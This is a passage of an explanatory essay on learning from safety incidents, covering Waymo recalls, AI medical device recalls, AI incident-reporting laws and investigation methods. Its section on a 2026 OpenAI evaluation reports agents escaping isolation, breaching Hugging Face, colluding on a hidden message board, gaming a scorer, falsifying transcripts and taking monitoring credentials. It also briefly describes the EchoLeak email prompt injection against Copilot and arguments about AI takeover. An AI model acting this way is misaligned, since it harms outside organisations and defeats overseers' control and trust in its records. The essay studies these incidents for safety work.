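The citations came over about seven weeks, at a rate of roughly one per 1.2 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour could cover that distance in 20 days. Waymo did not explain in the filing why its tests had missed the defect. The time of year may have been a factor, because cars meet few school buses in July and early August. Engineers could have simulated as many stopped buses as they liked.

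In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a number it needed to calculate a failure rate. It also asked what part remote staff had played in each incident.

On 12 January 2026, two months after the update, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives preliminary findings, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. Changing how the software treats a bus that it might be blocking could not have prevented this incident, because the remote worker gave the wrong answer.

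In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but citations miss some incidents, including the first one Waymo found, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

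Waymo has had similar trouble with motorway construction sites. Its filing for a recall of 3,871 cars, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 events on three days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Independent failures would rarely cluster like that, but the cars have similar software, so each one that reaches the same closed road is likely to make the same mistake. Millions of uneventful miles elsewhere are therefore little evidence that the cars will handle the next closure safely.

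The first six events were in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. In May, cars in the San Francisco area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo imposed restrictions again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a separate recall that month of cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

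### Medical devices

Waymo can examine recordings from every car, but the maker of an AI medical device often depends on hospitals to notice the device's errors. A single wrong result may look like an ordinary mistake.

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 separate recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were more common among devices without clinical validation. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. That percentage may exaggerate how early the problems appear, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. Still, dozens of recalls within a year suggest that the checks before authorisation missed defects that ordinary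 use could soon reveal.

A low number of incident reports is hard to interpret because a system can get worse without anyone noticing. Suppose a program that looks for tumours on scans misses 5% of them, as its maker expects. A hospital then buys a new scanner, and the program misses 10%. Each missed tumour looks the same as before, so a radiologist has no reason to report any one of them as a malfunction. Somebody would have to compare hundreds of scans with later diagnoses to see the change. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's adverse event reports for AI devices in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* and concluded that the existing reporting system is not good enough to assess the devices' safety.

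### AI agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026, an OpenAI test of how well several models could attack software itself caused harm. OpenAI gave the models fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have and ran them on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models were working as agents, meaning they could run commands and use tools over a long task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents, without being told to, got around the isolation and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

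Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risks of AI, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

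Impossible tasks were a major cause of the attack on Hugging Face. The main evaluation had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer instead of giving up, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

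A HAZOP team might have anticipated part of this by applying the guide word "no" to a task's solution and asking what a persistent agent would do without one. OpenAI also had several warnings from the agents' behaviour.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July outage don't learn how significant this is |
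| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes a shared internal service | The security team rebuilds the service, which erases the messages, and evaluations resume |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken into its systems | OpenAI doesn't yet know that its agents are responsible |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents | OpenAI stops the evaluations and connects them to Hugging Face |

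The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the other entries come from OpenAI's account. As at General Motors, different people held different pieces of the evidence. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the breach when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

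The repair in early July fixed the damaged service but not the agents' tendency to cheat and cooperate. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board. OpenAI attributes the tendency partly to training. Cheating and forbidden communication both became more common during one training run, and some of the cheating earned rewards.

OpenAI already had programs that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may overstate what monitoring could have done in July, because OpenAI has since improved its methods using what it learned from the incident. The company found that the safeguards and instructions in ChatGPT can make this kind of attack over 100 times less likely. If so, the models were much more dangerous in the laboratory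 than they would have been in ChatGPT, and a safety case for public release alone would not have covered the hazard.

OpenAI now isolates risky work more strictly and requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because nobody thought stopping was necessary. The company is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

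The outside researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of events. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although they wrote that the report noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own account. Agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined. The falsifications were small, but they affected the records that investigators need to reconstruct an incident.

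Other companies have disclosed similar incidents. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The disclosure came more than three months after the evaluations began to go wrong, and only after the attack on Hugging Face had become public. Axios reports that Meta also admitted that its models had hacked real systems in pre-release tests.

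### Will the first serious failure be survivable?

OpenAI's Sam Altman argued in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that developers should release increasingly capable systems one after another, so that people have time to adapt and developers can correct their mistakes while the stakes are still low. On this view, a developer that released nothing for years would encounter all its surprises at once, in a much more powerful system.

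The GPT-4o and Waymo cases give this argument some support. Both defects came to light within days or weeks of use, and Waymo reported no collisions from its defect. Software is also quick to repair. Waymo updated every affected car within two weeks, whereas General Motors took a decade to begin recalling cars with faulty ignition switches. But a bad update can spread just as fast. OpenAI's release of the flattering model was hardly gradual, since it took only two days.

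Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers cannot keep relying on incidents to reveal defects. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they distinguish AI systems that are too weak to overpower humanity from systems that could succeed. In their view, developers can safely experiment only on the weak ones, so they will find out whether their methods work on a stronger system only when they build it. If the methods fail then, nobody will be able to try again. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but which faces its real test only once it is out of reach.

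An AI system's operational profile, the conditions in which it is used, changes just as failure becomes irreversible. A weak system might behave well because it would gain nothing by rebelling. A long record of good behaviour would then be little evidence of how a system would behave if it could gain a great deal.

Even if the record did apply, it might not be enough. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past projects gives a 1 in 12 chance that an eleventh generation of models would cause a catastrophe after ten similar generations had not. A company might accept that risk of a model flattering users, which it can reverse in a day, but the same risk of human extinction would be intolerable.

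Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the argument depends on a sudden leap in ability. If progress is gradual, researchers can study systems that are only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and improve their methods each time. This is a strong objection, since a method that has worked on a series of similar systems is more likely to work on the next. But however small the steps, some system must be the first that could overpower its developers, and no one can test a method in that situation beforehand.

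In the Hugging Face attack, the agents escaped OpenAI's control while people could still stop them, and investigators could read much of their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that when the agents' reasoning mentioned falsifying transcripts, the aim was always to fool the scorer rather than people. The attack therefore gave OpenAI a chance to correct a dangerous tendency before it appeared in a more capable model.

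OpenAI had about six weeks of warnings before the attack, and its first fix failed within days. According to Axios, the agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. A system trying to deceive people could have left fewer signs. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to consider whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning and added that it might be the last warning we get.

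Gradual release works only if defects first appear in a mild form and developers correct them before the next step. These cases support the first condition better than the second. OpenAI removed the flattering model within days, but Waymo's cars were still passing school buses after the recall repair, and OpenAI's agents had a new message board within days of losing the old one. The DC-10 also had a survivable accident 21 months before its fatal one, and some doors were still unrepaired when the second accident happened.

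Developers can improve their chances by finding the cause of one failure before they build a stronger system. When OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs. It restarted the run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra*.

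## Rules, databases and investigations for AI incidents

Makers of cars and medical devices have long had to report dangerous failures to a regulator. Developers of language models had no such duty in Europe or the United States until the European Union, California and New York recently created one. Each law covers a narrow set of events, and the EU's broadest duty applies to almost no one yet.

### The EU's deadlines and their postponement

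The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, as "high-risk". Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report every "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't cover near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other definitions.

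*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the reporting deadlines. The provider must report an incident within 15 days of when it or the organisation using the system becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died and two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted. A provider must report immediately once it finds a causal link between the system and the incident reasonably likely, but it can send an incomplete report first.

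The provider must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff destroyed evidence that could have helped such a search when they rebuilt a crashed service and erased the agents' messages.

Most of the act began to apply on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) had postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it formally applies already.

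In practice, Article 73 applies to almost nothing, because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part. The amended act also exempts systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their providers later change the design significantly. A company selling a hiring program in December 2026 therefore almost certainly has no duty under Article 73, and it may never have one if it makes no such changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption is awkward for anyone looking for latent defects, because the oldest systems have the most exposure.

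The act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, termed models with systemic risk, to report serious incidents. The National Law Review notes that the EU did not delay this requirement. The European Commission published a reporting template for these developers on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

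### California, New York and crashes on American roads

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
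- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

California's law defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, so there are no official totals yet.

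New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's definition. An earlier version would have covered only much larger disasters, with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

The American rule with the longest record is a standing order from NHTSA, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA publishes the reports, although some companies, including Tesla, have withheld their descriptions of what happened. The reports also don't include the miles driven, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from them. The order covers only crashes, so Waymo's cars could repeatedly pass stopped school buses without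 the company having to report it.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious harm | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Serious harm | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | August 2025 |
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days or 24 hours | January 2026 |
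| New York | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| US crash order, as amended in 2025 | Crashes | 5 days if severe, monthly for many others | 2021 |

### One near miss under each definition

Suppose a hospital uses an assistant based on a frontier language model to set the rate of its infusion pumps. One night the assistant overlooks an injection and doubles a patient's rate. A nurse notices within a minute and stops the pump, and the patient is unharmed.

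| Rule or definition | Does the event count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Nobody suffered serious harm |
| California and New York | No | No injury, catastrophic risk or deception |
| FDA's rules for medical devices | Yes, if the assistant is a medical device and its maker hears of the event | The same malfunction could seriously injure the next patient |
| OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries | As a "hazard", not an "incident" | It could plausibly have led to harm |
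| AI Incident Database | Yes | The database accepts "near harm" |

None of the new AI laws would require a report, but the much older rules for medical devices might if somebody tells the maker.

If the patient had been seriously injured, the event would fit the EU's definition. But Article 73 requires providers of AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because other EU rules already cover injuries. Financial companies are in a similar position. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives a discriminatory loan decision as an example of what they would still have to report. In California, the injury would probably not have to be reported, because a wrong dose for one patient is not a catastrophic risk and hardly amounts to losing control of a model.

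California's rules do cover some events that harm nobody. If the assistant had falsified its records to get past its developer's monitoring, the developer might have had to report the deception, but would first have had to decide whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but apparently to fool an automatic scorer rather than the company. They did this during an evaluation, but it was designed to test hacking, not deception. A lawyer could argue for or against having to report the incident, and the company that would have to file the report makes the first judgement.

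### What the public databases can show

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and its editors publish those that meet its definition. It ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches news coverage automatically. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that both take their incidents from news articles, which rarely include the records needed to identify a cause.

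The press chooses stories that interest readers. Suppose robotaxis injure 100 people in a year and newspapers cover half of the cases, while medical chatbots harm 100,000 people and newspapers cover one case in 10,000. A database built from news reports would contain 50 robotaxi incidents and 10 chatbot incidents. A reader might conclude that robotaxis were the bigger problem, although chatbots had harmed a thousand times as many people.

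The number of incidents also depends on how the editors count. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released could have encouraged delusions in many users. An editor could record one incident for the release or one for each user harmed. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an unsolved problem in the field, along with how to decide when an incident begins and ends.

Classification adds more uncertainty. The AI Incident Database uses several sets of categories, some for the technical cause and others for the harm, but has applied none of them to every entry. Having several sets is useful because a hospital and a software engineer may want to search the same incidents differently. But broad categories can hide the detail an engineer needs. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread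 stop sign. Both could be classified as a collision with injuries caused by unfamiliar conditions.

A database of news reports can still be useful at the start of a hazard analysis. If the hospital's analysts find one article about an assistant that overlooked an injection, they can add that scenario to their list without knowing how common it is. But they can't use the database to calculate a failure rate or treat the absence of an entry as evidence of safety.

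### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Several researchers want governments to run better incident reporting systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine American industries and identifies seven choices that the designers of any such system have to make. NASA's confidential reporting system and the EU's Article 73 differ on nearly all of them.

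| Choice | NASA's aviation reports | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Anyone in aviation, to an agency that can't punish them | Providers, to authorities that can |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and fundamental rights |
| How far the danger has developed | From a hazard to a near miss | Actual harm |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
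| Identity of the reporter | Removed | Known to the authority |
| What happens next | Alerts and a public database | Investigation and corrective action |

Wei and Heim found that few incident reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the threat of punishment discourages reports. A government that wants both may need a separate system for each.

The fourth choice matters most for latent defects. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and under 1% caused major harm. A system that accepted only reports of major harm would have excluded over 99% of those incidents, and it would receive no reports about a defect that had not yet hurt anyone.

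Deciding who reports is harder for AI than for aviation. In a European survey of consumers who had problems with a product, 81% complained to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. In the hospital example, the nurse would probably complain to the company that sold the assistant. The developer of the underlying model might never hear of the error, even if other assistants built on it were overlooking information in the same way in banks and law firms.

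Many people have suggested copying NASA's system, but Wei and Heim doubt that it would work as well for AI. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar system, also run by NASA. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which hardly exist at AI companies.

### What an investigator needs from an agent

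An engineer who reads only that an assistant doubled a dose learns little about what to fix. Ezell and colleagues propose tracing an agent's failure through three kinds of cause. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and surrounding software. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes that result, which they divide into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They use this last category only to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

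In the hospital, the same double dose could have several explanations, each of which would leave different traces in the logs.

| Possible cause | What the logs would show |
|---|---|
| Context: missing information | The chart software never sent the assistant a record of the injection |
| Observation | The assistant received the record but did not mention it in its reasoning |
| Understanding | It mentioned the injection but took it for a different drug |
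| Decision-making | It recognised the injection and raised the rate anyway |
| Action | It chose the right rate but sent the wrong number to the pump |

Whether to repair the chart software or retrain the model depends on whether the software was at fault or the model misinterpreted the record. The model's written reasoning is only a clue to the cause, because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

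To distinguish these causes, an investigator needs a timestamped record of every input and output of the model and the software around it. Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording changes to the system, the exact model version, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. To reproduce the failure, the investigator may need the random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) and access to the model.

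They illustrate the difficulty with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw but did not explain in its public notices whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and followed them anyway. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the fix dealt with the cause.

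Logs also have to be kept until somebody asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept most inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange to have nothing stored. If the nurse first mentioned the double dose at a meeting seven weeks later, a log kept for 30 days would already have been deleted. Keeping everything for years would be expensive and put patients' privacy at risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs for a fixed initial period, and for longer after an incident or where an agent does especially risky work, which would surely include setting pump rates.

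### Using incidents to test a safety case

Once investigators know what happened, they can compare it with the safety case, which gives the developer's reasons for considering the system safe. Koopman, the main author of the American safety standard UL 4600, has proposed this for driverless cars, and the standard includes it. Engineers attach a measurement and a limit to each claim in the safety case. If the measurement exceeds its limit in service, the claim is wrong and they have to re-examine it, even if nobody has been hurt.

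The hospital assistant's safety case might include three claims that the double dose puts to the test.

| Claim | What one near miss shows |
|---|---|
| The assistant receives a record of every injection | False, if the chart software left this one out |
| It sets a dangerous rate at most once in 100,000 times | Very little |
| Nurses stop 99% of dangerous doses in time | Slight support, since a nurse stopped this one |

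A single exception is enough to refute the first claim. Testing the second requires the number of dangerous rates and the number of times the assistant was used. If the hospital uses the assistant 20,000 times a year, the claim allows for an average of 0.2 dangerous rates a year. If the claim is true, the chance of at least one in a year is still 18%, so the near miss could be bad luck. But the chance of three or more is only about 0.1%, so after a third near miss within the year the developer should reject the claim, even though no patient has been harmed.

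The support for the third claim is weak because the hospital may not know about the doses that nurses failed to stop. A manager would be wrong to celebrate each near miss as proof that the nurses' checks worked.

Similarly, OpenAI plans to pause training runs whose safety case turns out to be flawed. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on those systems in use and check that the systems still comply. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan this monitoring.

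The method works only if the claims are specific enough for an incident to contradict them. The claim that "appropriate safeguards reduce the risk of overdose" is too vague for that. Incident reports from the ward also have to reach the people who maintain the safety case, who may work for a different company from the one that sold the assistant.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their failures, so a purely voluntary system would probably receive the most reports from the most conscientious ones. Compulsory reporting may also change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study in which consumer complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. One likely reason is that the companies took more care.

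Opponents worry about the burden of reporting. The United States already has at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, spread over 22 agencies and sometimes duplicating each other. A single form and a short first report would reduce the work, but the authorities would also have to agree on what the form is for. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's draft template includes a field for an incident's "end date" without specifying whether that means the day the harm stopped or the day the provider fixed the system.

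The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. A detailed account of how someone got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same, and developers don't want competitors to read about their training methods. The AI Act therefore requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential. But too much confidentiality would defeat the purpose of reporting. If the regulator published only yearly totals, a hospital would learn as little from an incident at another hospital with the same assistant as TWA's pilots learned from United's near miss.

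Fear of lawsuits may also make reports less honest. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. Legislators could keep reports of near misses out of court while requiring companies to preserve their logs, so that companies could not protect themselves by deleting evidence.

Unclear definitions are probably the easiest problem to fix. When NHTSA's requirements for documents about defects were vague, some car manufacturers denied that problems were related to safety. One later recalled cars for a problem it had denied was a safety issue. California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" could lead to similar arguments. A list of observable events would make such arguments harder. It might include a model using credentials that nobody gave it, switching off a monitor, or continuing a task after an order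 to stop.

Such a list would also include near misses, for which Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system in AI. Companies can't rely on automatic monitors alone to find them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Individual reports would be impractical for common failures. If a model gives 100 million replies a day and one in 100,000 is dangerous, its developer would have to file 1,000 reports a day. The developer could instead send the regulator quarterly counts of each kind of failure, as car manufacturers do with warranty claims, together with the number of replies it had checked. The regulator could then calculate a failure rate and see whether it fell after a repair.
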